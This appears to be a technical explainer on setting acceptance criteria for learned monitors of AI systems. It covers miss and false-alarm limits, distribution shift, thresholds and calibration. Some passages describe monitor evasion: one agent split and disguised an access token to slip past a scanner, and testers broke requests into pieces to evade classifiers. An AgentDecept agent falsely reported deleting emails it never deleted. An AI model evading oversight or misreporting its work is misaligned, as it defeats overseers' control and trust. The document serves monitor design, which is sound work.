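# Acceptance criteria for learned monitors of AI systems under distribution shift

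## Learned monitors and what it means to accept one

A learned monitor is a trained or prompted model that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning, actions or internal activations for signs of failure or misuse. Companies that offer large language models run such monitors to catch users who seek help with cyberattacks or weapons. They also use them to catch unauthorised actions by agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. When the monitor flags a case, the operator may block the answer, pause the session or send the transcript to a human reviewer.

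Every monitor misses some failures and flags some harmless cases. Before relying on one, an operator has to decide how much of each kind of error the service can tolerate, then test whether the monitor stays within those limits. This is difficult because of distribution shift, a difference between the monitor's training or test data and the data it receives in use. A monitor that passed its test in March may do much worse in June, and the operator may see no sign of it.

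### Kinds of monitor

Probes need the least computation of the learned monitors. A probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an account of Anthropic's safeguards, estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the classifier takes about 8 billion.

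A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples to score text for harm. It reads the prompt, the answer, or the whole exchange. A prompted language model needs no such training. The operator gives a general-purpose model a written instruction and the case to judge, then takes the verdict from its reply. Such a monitor can read a long transcript, including tool calls and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone.

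*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares all three on the task of telling whether a hint planted in a problem steered a model's answer. The prompted monitor is a 14-billion-parameter model that receives the problem, the hint and the response and replies yes or no. The text classifier is a language model fine-tuned to make the same judgement, and the probe uses the answering model's activations. The choice between text and activations also matters after deployment. Duan (2026) points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that an operator can carry a text classifier over from one monitored model to another fairly easily, whereas a probe depends on the internal geometry of one version of the model.

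Operators often build a cascade from a monitor that takes little compute and one that takes more. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe scores every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a fine-tuned classifier, and a weighted mix of the two scores determines which are flagged. In a month's trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%. A false alarm by the probe only uses some extra compute, so its designers can make it sensitive. But a failure that the probe misses never reaches the classifier, so improving the classifier won't help catch it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use the probe alone for cases where its score is very low or very high, and a prompted language model for those in between. In both designs, an acceptance test has to treat the whole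 cascade as one monitor, because the operator acts on its final flags.

### From score to flag

A probe or a fine-tuned classifier produces a score *s*, which is turned into a decision by a threshold *τ*. The monitor flags a case if *s* > *τ*. Raising *τ* reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more failures. A prompted model may return only a yes or no, in which case the operator has no threshold to adjust and the wording of the instruction determines how readily the model flags a case.

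Developers commonly report a monitor's quality as an AUC (also AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. AUC measures ranking across all thresholds, but an operator will use only one, and a monitor with a high AUC can perform badly there. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a test suite in which instructions hidden in a tool's output are meant to hijack an agent. One probe ranked single attempts with an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the hidden instruction. The sample is small, and falls short of the 40 cases Gao had set beforehand as the minimum, but detecting none of 38 is still a poor result.

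Each of those 38 cases included up to ten attempts, so it matters which unit is being judged. A monitor can judge a token, an exchange, a single action or a whole session, and the unit it scores may differ from the unit people label. Cunningham and colleagues had labels for whole exchanges, but their probe had to score every token so that it could interrupt an answer midway. Long harmless answers would trigger the alarm constantly if one odd token were enough, so the team averaged the probe's raw scores over a window of 16 tokens during training and used a running average in deployment.

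The gap between units is wider for agents. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of harmless actions and any alarm interrupts the task. If the alarms are independent, a harmless task with *n* actions triggers at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.05)^*n*. Gao gives this probability as 23% for five actions, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. In practice, alarms within one task tend to cluster, which lowers the probability, but measuring the reduction requires testing on whole tasks.

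A monitor that judges actions one at a time can also miss a failure that spans several of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the agent when it detected an access token, so the agent split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them at runtime. Each step could pass as acceptable, but the sequence was plainly a way around the scanner. OpenAI's response included a monitor that reviews the session as it unfolds and can pause it.

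### Error rates and an example service

Consider an invented service that handles 1,000,000 agent sessions a month. In 1 session in 10,000, or 100 a month, the agent takes a serious unauthorised action. The operator tolerates at most 5 undetected failures and 1,000 false alarms a month. A monitor exactly at both limits would produce these counts:

| | Serious unauthorised action | Harmless session |
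|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 998,900 |

A positive is a case the monitor should flag, here any of the 100 sessions in the first column. The miss rate is the share of positives that the monitor does not flag, 5 out of 100 or 5%, and recall is the remaining 95%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 1,000 out of 999,900 or about 0.1%. Both rates are calculated within a single column of the table. Precision is calculated from the top row, as the share of flagged cases that are positives, and is 95 out of 1,095 or a little under 9%. More than nine in ten flags are false despite the low false-alarm rate, because harmless sessions outnumber failures by almost 10,000 to 1.

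The base rate is the share of all cases that are positives, which is 0.01% for this service. Overall accuracy is useless at such a low base rate, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 99.99% of sessions and would miss all 100 failures.

The unit matters here too, because the operator's limits are per session. If the monitor scored each action and each session had 20 actions, a false alarm rate of 1 in 20,000 harmless actions would be enough to keep false alarms to at most 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions, however the alarms cluster.

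### Kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians distinguish three ways data can change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines them for medical AI, and the definitions also apply to monitors.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right verdict on any given input stays the same. This happens in a hospital when the patient population changes, and to a monitor when customers begin to paste in whole code repositories where they used to write a paragraph. The added length matters in practice, since Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts could fail on long ones.

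In label shift, the base rate changes, but positives and harmless cases each look the same as before. In medicine, this happens in flu season, when more patients have flu but the symptoms are the same. The effect on a monitor is easy to overlook because its miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. If the example service's agents failed ten times as often, the monitor would still miss 5% of failures, but that would now be 50 a month, against a tolerance of 5. If the agents instead failed a tenth as often as before, with the same false-alarm rate, fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be real, and reviewers might stop taking flags seriously.

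Concept drift is a change in which label is correct for the same input. For example, new clinical guidelines can mean that a reading once considered healthy now leads to a diagnosis. Similarly, if an operator decides that agents need approval before they write to a shared database, sessions with unapproved writes that were once labeled harmless become positives, even though the transcripts are the same. Real changes usually mix the three kinds of shift. A large new customer may bring longer prompts, a different failure rate, and its own rules on what agents may do.

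Monitors of AI systems face two further shifts. One is a new version of the monitored model. Duan trained linear probes on two open models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and measured them again after routine updates to the models. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, the probes' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of the combinations tested, compared with 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. The damage also depended on the probe's task, from 8% of combinations for probes on refusal to 57% for probes on personal data. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly survived but no longer lay along the direction the old probes used. Larger models may behave differently, but these results make it unsafe to assume that a probe's test result still holds after fine-tuning. A text classifier does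 not depend on the activations, but its inputs also change if the new version writes or acts differently.

The other is adaptation to the monitor. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how testers got past its first classifiers, which checked prompts and answers separately, by breaking a request into innocent-looking pieces or having the model use code names. Anthropic responded with the classifier that reads both sides of the exchange. The agent with the split access token adapted in much the same way, within a single session and with no human attacker. Unlike ordinary drift, people and systems that adapt seek out the monitor's weak points, so a miss rate measured on last year's attacks will tend to understate the current one.

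### Why degradation is silent

A monitor that has begun to miss failures keeps returning valid scores at the usual speed, with no error message like the one a crashed server produces. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, call such events silent failures. Their review of 94 sources also shows that little is known about catching them. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

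The underlying problem is a shortage of correct labels. Dolin and colleagues note that true outcomes after deployment are often delayed, costly or missing. In medicine, the patient's later course sometimes reveals the true outcome, but an unauthorised action that nobody noticed may never come to light. The labels that do exist are mostly for cases the monitor flagged, because those are the cases people review. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents brought only apparently problematic interactions to human attention. Reviewing only flagged cases shows how precise the monitor is but gives no direct information about what it misses.

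The example service shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that reviewers confirm 95 failures a month through the spring and only 60 in June. The agents may have improved, so that about 63 sessions went wrong and the monitor caught its usual 95% of them. Or the agents may be unchanged, so that 100 sessions went wrong and the monitor's miss rate rose from 5% to 40%. Reviewers confirm 60 failures in either case, so the operator needs labels for sessions that the monitor passed to tell which happened. Some operators collect such labels. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends on for further review a random 5% of the activity that clears its first-stage probes.

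### What an acceptance criterion contains

An acceptance criterion is a limit on an error rate, together with a confidence level, the traffic it covers and the conditions under which it lapses. For the example service, one criterion could be that the monitor misses at most 5% of sessions with a serious unauthorised action, at 95% confidence, across all customers and supported languages. It would lapse when the operator changes the agents' model, the monitor, its threshold or the tools that agents may call. False alarms need a separate criterion. "The monitor is 95% accurate" is not an adequate criterion because it leaves out which cases it covers, which type of error it limits and how long it applies.

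The criterion includes a confidence level because a test uses a finite number of cases, so a weak monitor can pass by luck. At 95% confidence, a monitor whose true miss rate exceeds the limit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing. The scope needs more care than it usually gets. It should include the unit on which an alarm counts and the moment at which the monitor reads its score, which are two of the eight fields in the "contract" Gao proposes for any claim about a probe. The moment matters because a monitor that detects a database deletion from the log can have good recall but is too late to prevent the deletion. The expiry conditions follow from the kinds of shift. If a criterion for a probe stays in force after the model is fine-tuned, the odds are roughly even, on Duan's evidence, that it rests on an outdated measurement.

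An acceptance test is planned in advance to decide whether a monitor meets the criterion. Passing it is evidence about the test cases and the source they came from, but doesn't establish that the result holds for today's traffic. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, thresholds set to keep false alarms within 10% on one group of harmless cases produced false-alarm rates of 19% to 20% on another. The procedure for setting the thresholds was sound, but the cases had changed. Gao calculates that if both groups had come from the same source, the chance of an overshoot as large as the main probe's would have been about 1 in 570.

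Whether people may rely on the monitor is a separate decision that depends only partly on error rates. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), which concerns AI agents inside the companies that develop them, separates the claim that a monitor would detect a rogue agent from the claims that monitors run everywhere they should and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. Trust is a particular concern where a developer builds the monitor from its own models. The example service's monitor could also meet both limits and still protect nobody if reviewers cannot get through 1,095 flagged sessions a month in time to stop the 95 that matter.

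## Setting the miss rate and false-alarm limits

An operator can usually say how many undetected failures and how much wasted review its service can absorb. A test measures rates, so the operator has to turn those counts into limits on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, using two equations:

- undetected failures = cases × base rate × miss rate
- false alarms = harmless cases × false-alarm rate

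The example service has 1,000,000 sessions a month, of which 0.01%, or 100, are failures. At most 5 of these failures can go undetected, so the miss rate can be at most 5/100, or 5%. The other 999,900 sessions are harmless, and at most 1,000 of them can trigger false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.1%.

Both limits depend on traffic. If the number of sessions doubles and the tolerated counts stay the same, the limits fall to 2.5% and 0.05%. The miss-rate limit also depends on the base rate, which the operator may know only roughly. With 200 failures a month in the same traffic, the monitor could miss only 2.5% of them. Calculating the limit from the highest plausible base rate is therefore safer.

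The equations give averages. If a monitor misses exactly 5% of failures and its misses are independent, more than 5 failures will go undetected in about 38% of months. An operator who wants at most 5 undetected failures in 95% of months needs a miss rate of about 2.6%. In the example service, 5 is a monthly average, so the limit remains 5%.

### Where the tolerated counts come from

Reviewers' available time usually determines how many false alarms are tolerated. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity should set the false-alarm limit, and cites earlier experiments in which people could review only 2% of an agent's runs. On the example service, reviewing 2% would mean 20,000 sessions a month, or about 3,300 hours of work at ten minutes each. The 1,095 flags that the service expects at its limits would take about 180 hours. A limit of 0.1% is strict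 but realistic, since Anthropic's two-stage classifier system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in its trial.

The miss rate has no such natural limit, so the operator has to set one by estimating how much damage an undetected failure would do and whether backups or other safeguards would contain it.

Some evaluations set a minimum precision instead. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors meant to warn in advance, requires a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, assuming a base rate of 8%. At the example service's limits, about 9% of flags are real. Requiring 70% precision at the same recall would cut the permitted false alarms from 1,000 a month, which reviewers have time to check, to about 41.

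Precision also depends on the base rate, even if the monitor stays the same. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. They calculated that if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, one of their own detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would have a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. With the same error rates and the example service's base rate of 0.01%, it would raise roughly 2,500 false alerts for every real one. Precision measured on a test set rich in attacks is therefore a poor guide to the reviewers' workload, whereas the two error rates can be combined with any base rate to estimate it.

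### Why AUROC cannot be the criterion

AUROC, the ranking measure also called AUC, equals the monitor's average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. The example service can use only rates from 0% to 0.1%, which are one thousandth of that range. A monitor that detected nothing at those rates and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.999 but be useless to the service.

Real monitors show a milder version of the same problem. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressure, such as a limit on searches or an order from a supposed authority. A language model judged whether each agent had misreported its work. In one run, an agent used up its quota, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. To detect such false claims, the researchers fed the transcripts to a separate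 open model and trained a probe on that model's activations.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with false claims and 295 without. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms on neutral turns, it caught all 37 positive runs. At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%), and at 1% it caught 7 (18.9%). The small sample makes these percentages imprecise, but the drop is too large to ignore. An operator who could tolerate false alarms on only 1% of neutral turns would miss about four in five positives, even though the probe ranks cases almost perfectly.

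Choosing a monitor by AUROC can also lead to the wrong choice, because a monitor with a lower AUROC can have both higher recall and fewer false alarms at the threshold in use. In an exploratory experiment on predicting a model's refusals, Gao trained one probe to perform well specifically at false-alarm rates of up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold set for a 10% limit its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt at a 5% limit reduced recall from 72% to 57%, so the experiment doesn't show that this kind of training reliably improves probes.

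The measure is still useful in research. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it to study how well a model's activations separate truthful from deceptive answers, which doesn't depend on any particular threshold. The same paper acknowledges that a lie detector in service would need a strict false-alarm limit. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) recommends judging monitors at the threshold they will use, and cites a precedent from privacy research, where attacks that try to tell whether a record was in a model's training data can have high average accuracy but identify no training records at a realistic threshold.

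### From steps to sessions

The example service's limits are per session, so the operator has to convert any false-alarm rate measured per step. Suppose that each session has 200 steps and the monitor's false-alarm rate is 0.1% per step. If false alarms are independent, the share of harmless sessions with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 18%.

The monitor would interrupt about 181,000 harmless sessions a month instead of 1,000, despite apparently meeting the 0.1% limit.

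That figure would be lower if alarms cluster. Gao gives bounds that hold for any pattern of alarms. With a step rate of *p* and *n* steps, the session rate is between *p* and *np*, capped at 100%. Here the range is 0.1% to 20%, which is too wide for a decision without data on whole sessions. With only step-level data, the operator would need a step rate of at most 1 in 200,000 to be sure of meeting the session limit.

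Converting false alarms from a per-turn to a per-run rate makes the AgentDecept results even less favourable. Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false alarms per neutral turn, and their runs average 16 turns. If alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would produce a false alarm in about 28% of harmless 16-turn runs, and a 5% rate in about 56%. The threshold that caught every false claim might therefore interrupt more than half of harmless runs.

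The miss rate per session can be lower than the miss rate per step when a failure is spread over several steps, because the monitor has several chances to catch it. The monitor has only one chance to catch a failure that consists of a single irreversible command.

### Separate limits or one weighted loss

The example service sets separate limits on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and a monitor must meet both. The alternative is a weighted loss, which multiplies each error rate by a weight and adds the results. The service would then choose the monitor with the lowest total, so a monitor could make up for more misses with fewer false alarms.

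Weights have a clear meaning when they come from costs. If a miss costs *a* and a false alarm costs *b*, the example service's expected monthly cost is

100 × *a* × miss rate + 999,900 × *b* × false-alarm rate.

Harmless sessions are so common that weighting the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equally would imply that one miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. Weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate would reduce that number to 1,000.

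Kramár and colleagues used a weighted loss to choose thresholds and compare probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to misses and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. They wanted the probe almost never to flag ordinary users but could accept an occasional flag on, say, a student's question about a past breach. The published totals match a calculation that averages the error rates within each of these three groups, applies the weights and divides by their sum, 57. For one of their attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, the calculation is:

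| Group | Weight | Average error rate | Weight × rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False alarms, ordinary traffic | 50 | 0.15% | 7.5% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 2 | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Misses, attacks | 5 | 35.9% | 179.6% |
| Total | 57 | | 200.4% |

The probe missed 36% of attacks on average and 88% of those in very long prompts, yet its loss was only about 3.5% (200.4% divided by 57). The long prompts were one of five attack sets, so they carried only a fifth of the weight on misses. Missing every long attack would add about 1.8 percentage points to the loss, exactly as much as a rise of 2 percentage points in false alarms on ordinary traffic. Another probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 6.5% of long harmless prompts, and its loss was worse, at 4.5%. Separate limits on misses and false alarms could have rejected both probes.

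Kramár and colleagues also had to correct their choice of weights. They first gave misses a weight of 1, and with that weight an attention probe had a loss of 0.94%, among the lowest of all the monitors they compared, while missing 92% of long attacks. They raised the weight to 5 after seeing how high the miss rates were. They had recorded each rate separately, and their paper reports them in full. An operator who received only the loss would not have seen that the probe missed most long attacks, and so would have had no reason to question the weight.

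Weighted losses are still useful during development. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and needed one number to pick the best. They also tried hard cutoffs for false alarms, but found the sudden jumps in the measure confusing. Separate limits also ignore differences below the cutoff, so under a 5% limit a miss rate of 4.9% counts as no worse than zero. A sensible compromise is to require every candidate to meet the separate limits, then use a weighted loss to choose among those that do.

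### Limits by severity and by slice

Even a separate limit on misses averages over failures of different severity. Suppose that 10 of the example service's 100 monthly failures destroy data and the other 90 are easy to reverse. A monitor that misses 5 of the destructive failures and none of the others meets the limit with an overall miss rate of 5%, although it misses half of the most serious failures. The operator can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each level of severity, calculated as the number of misses it can tolerate divided by the number of failures at that level. If it can accept one undetected data loss every two months, the limit for destructive failures is 0.5 misses out of 10 failures a month, or 5%.

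An update can also improve a monitor's average performance while making it unacceptable on one slice, a part of the traffic that the operator tests separately. Only a limit on that slice will reveal this. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) took four detectors that read a model's internal signals and tested them on twelve families of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. Some detectors had a high AUROC for a family but caught few of its prompts at a strict false-alarm limit. Changing a detector's reference examples to catch more of one family could also make it catch fewer of another.

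The weight given to the worst slice should depend on the source of the failures. If agents make mistakes at random, the average miss rate, weighted by how often each kind of mistake occurs, predicts how many will go undetected. But attackers look for the monitor's weak points, so for deliberate misuse the miss-rate limit should hold in every slice they could easily choose, such as a particular language.

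False-alarm limits should also apply to each slice of the data. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, a monitor that read only the visible text flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging app Slack. The monitor raised only two false alarms, both involving Slack, so the rate is uncertain. Tehabsim and colleagues found a larger effect when they set a threshold for 5% false alarms on curated instructions and applied it to prompts from real users. One detector then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts, depending on the monitored model.

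Gao describes two ways to limit misses and false alarms. An operator can require the worst group to stay below a common rate, or give each group its own limit. The common rate is fairer to small groups, while separate limits suit services where a false alarm is worse for some users than for others. Each additional group needs enough labelled cases to test it, so an operator will have to set separate limits only where differences between groups would change its decision.

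### Who bears each error

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) describes the direct harms of both kinds of error. A miss lets misbehaviour escape detection, while false alarms trigger needless interventions and can overwhelm human reviewers. On the example service, a miss mostly harms customers and third parties, since an agent may have deleted their records or sent out their data. False alarms burden reviewers and users whose sessions the monitor interrupts.

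Monitor errors can affect customers very unevenly. A customer with 10,000 sessions a month could receive 500 false alarms, one in every 20 sessions, and use only half of the service's allowance. That customer will probably complain, but a customer harmed by an undetected failure may not know it happened. An operator that adjusts its limits in response to complaints will therefore tend to accept more misses. Setting the limits before deployment, and giving a say to the people whom misses would harm, offers some protection.

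The harm a false alarm does can depend on what happens after a flag. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector to decide which answers needed careful review while training a model. In the standard version, a false alarm sends an honest answer to an expensive labeller. In a cheaper version, the system penalises every flagged answer without review, so a false alarm saves the labeller's time but trains the model against an honest answer.

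Hollinsworth and colleagues worked in the opposite order, fixing recall first and then measuring the false-alarm rate. At 90% recall, detectors for models with more than a billion parameters flagged under 3% of honest answers when trained and tested on the same dataset. For the Qwen models, the rate exceeded 30% when the detector was trained on a different dataset. Fixing recall first makes sense where a miss is intolerable, but someone has to deal with the resulting false alarms. In the researchers' tests, the cheaper version did not produce more undetected deception even with many false alarms, though they did not examine the effect on the model's other abilities.

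### When no threshold meets both limits

Sometimes a monitor cannot meet both limits at any threshold. None of the models in *PreAct-Bench* met its two requirements, which its developers call lenient. Some monitors can meet the false-alarm limit only by flagging nothing. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns of agent failures from the early part of a run, sorts runs into a small number of risk levels. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it raised no alerts in 25 of 48 experiments. Too many successful runs had reached the highest risk level, so any threshold that met the limit excluded even that level. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats this as a property of the monitor, which has a floor on its false-alarm rate. If the floor is above the limit, no usable threshold exists. A monitor that never flags anything has a false-alarm rate of zero, so an operator that checks only that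 limit could accept it by mistake.

A finer score may help if the current scale is too coarse. If failures and harmless cases overlap, the operator needs more information, such as from a second monitor that checks the first one's flags. On the example service, the first monitor could flag 2% of harmless sessions, about 20,000 a month, if the second cleared 19 out of 20 of them. Misses from both monitors would count toward the same limit. If the first misses 3% of failures and the second wrongly clears 2% of the failures it receives, together they miss just under 5%.

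The operator can also change the service. Paying for 5,000 reviews a month would permit a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.5%. Requiring approval for dangerous actions might halve the number of failures to 50 a month, so a 10% miss rate would still leave 5 undetected. This assumes the remaining failures are no harder to detect, which the operator would need to test. Asking the user to confirm an action instead of pausing the session makes each false alarm less disruptive and may justify a higher false-alarm limit.

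If none of this works, the operator can accept the monitor only for slices where it meets both limits, and keep agents from acting unsupervised elsewhere. The operator can also use the monitor to help reviewers find cases, without relying on it to prevent harm. Relaxing a limit just because the monitor failed it would leave the service with more undetected failures or more false alarms than the operator had said were tolerable.

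## Calibrating scores and choosing the threshold

Once an operator has set its limits, it needs to choose a threshold at which the monitor meets them. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of failure, and a round threshold such as 0.5 may not meet the limits even if the monitor is good. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) compared two camera-based detectors trained on the same dataset. Both ranked images almost perfectly, with AUCs of about 0.99, but at a threshold of 0.5 one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. To keep misses within 5%, they needed thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.42, respectively.

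An operator can calibrate the scores so that they work as probabilities, or it can choose a threshold directly from labelled cases without interpreting the scores. The example service's limits require only the threshold. Calibration matters when reviewers see the scores, or when a score determines how urgently someone looks at a session.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between a monitor's scores, read as probabilities, and how often cases with those scores are positives. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 sessions that score 0.3 are failures. To check this, an operator sorts labelled cases into bins by score and compares each bin's mean score with its share of positives. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and a well-calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two,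 weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |mean score − share of positives|

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a version of this measure that compares a model's confidence in its verdict with its accuracy. They tested nine guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. They consider an ECE above 10% poor, and the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for answers. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. On jailbreak prompts, one model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. A monitor can therefore classify well and still produce misleading probabilities, though newer models may be better calibrated.

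A low ECE can be misleading too. Suppose that the example service's monitor produces only three scores and is perfectly calibrated on training data in which half the sessions were failures. A month of live traffic might then look like this:

| Score | Sessions | Failures | Share that are failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.0% | 997,905 | 2 | 0.0002% | 2.0 |
| 96.8% | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | 96.5 |
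| 99.9% | 1,095 | 95 | 8.7% | 91.2 |

The monitor flags the 1,095 sessions that score 99.9%, but fewer than one in ten of them are failures. This error barely affects the ECE, which is only about 2.2%, because the flagged sessions make up 0.1% of traffic and add just 0.1 percentage points. The operator therefore has to measure calibration separately for the highest scores. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would help little because it would contain about 11 flagged sessions, of which probably one would be a real failure.

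A forecaster can optimise a proper score, on average, only by reporting its true probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the monitor's score and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a harmless session as 0. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Unlike ECE, both also depend on how well the monitor separates failures from harmless sessions. On the example service, a monitor that gave every session a score of 0.01% would detect no failures but still have an ECE of zero.

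Proper scores are still a poor way to choose a monitor when failures are this rare. A monitor that gives every session a 0.01% chance of failure has a Brier score of about 0.0001. The monitor in the table has a worse (higher) score of about 0.0023, even though it can catch 95 of 100 failures.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

The scores in the table are too high because failures were much more common in the training data than in live traffic. Bayes' rule provides a correction. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

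odds of failure given the score = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often failures receive this score than harmless sessions do. If only the base rate changes, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds).

If a monitor trained on data that is half positives gives a score of 0.99, the odds of failure in that data are 99 to 1 and the prior odds are 1 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the prior odds become 1 to 9,999. The new odds of failure are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, so the probability of failure is about 1%.

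The same correction fixes the scores in the table. A score of 99.9% there corresponds to odds of about 950 to 1. Dividing by 9,999 gives odds of about 0.095, or a probability of 8.7%. The Brier score falls to about 0.00009, slightly better than the score of the monitor that detects nothing. But no session now scores above 8.7%, so the operator also has to lower the threshold. If it stayed at 50%, the monitor would never flag anything.

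The correction holds only under pure label shift, and only if the scores were calibrated at the old base rate. Harmless cases often change too, because real users write differently from the curated examples developers train on. This changes the likelihood ratio, so the operator needs new labelled data to estimate it.

The old prior odds must be those of the training data, which may not be half positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that when positives are extremely scarce, probes generally do better with many extra harmless examples than with equal numbers of each. If a probe's training data contained 10 positives and 990 harmless cases, a calibrated score of 0.5 would correspond to a probability of about 1% on the example service. Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to generate more positives, which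 helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Generated positives also change the training base rate, and they may not look like real failures.

### Recalibration

If the base-rate correction isn't enough, the operator can learn a new mapping from scores to probabilities using labelled cases. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)),

where *s* is the original score and the data determine *a* and *b*. If *s* is in log-odds, the base-rate correction is the special case in which *a* is 1 and *b* is the logarithm of the ratio of prior odds. Temperature scaling, another common method, adjusts only the slope. Liu and colleagues found that it helped more with guard models' verdicts on answers. For prompts, a correction for a model's lean towards one label worked well and needed no labelled validation set.

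Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of positives falls as the score rises, which produces a step function rather than a smooth curve. It can correct more complicated calibration errors than Platt scaling, but it needs more data, especially at the top of the scale, where the example service has few failures.

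Strictly increasing recalibration preserves the ranking of cases. A failure that scored below 5,000 harmless sessions will still score below them, and every threshold on the new scale flags the same cases as some threshold on the old one. Platt scaling with a positive slope therefore doesn't change the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Isotonic regression can make it slightly worse, because it can give the same score to cases that used to have different scores, and a threshold can no longer separate them. Only a method that treats some cases differently from others, such as fitting a separate curve for each language, can reorder them.

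An operator that finds its monitor missing more failures than before can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or improve the monitor. Recalibrating won't fix the problem. No threshold could separate some of Sandireddy's missed images from empty scenes, because the detector had found nothing in those images and so both scored zero.

### Conformal risk control for the miss rate

Conformal risk control uses labelled cases to set a threshold that keeps the expected error below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The miss rate qualifies, since lowering the threshold can't cause more misses. The method doesn't require calibrated scores, because it uses only the order of the scores.

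For the miss rate it works as follows:

1. Collect *n* labelled positives that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Score them.
3. For each possible threshold, count the number of misses, *k*.
4. Keep the thresholds for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most the limit.
5. Use the highest of these, since it produces the fewest false alarms.

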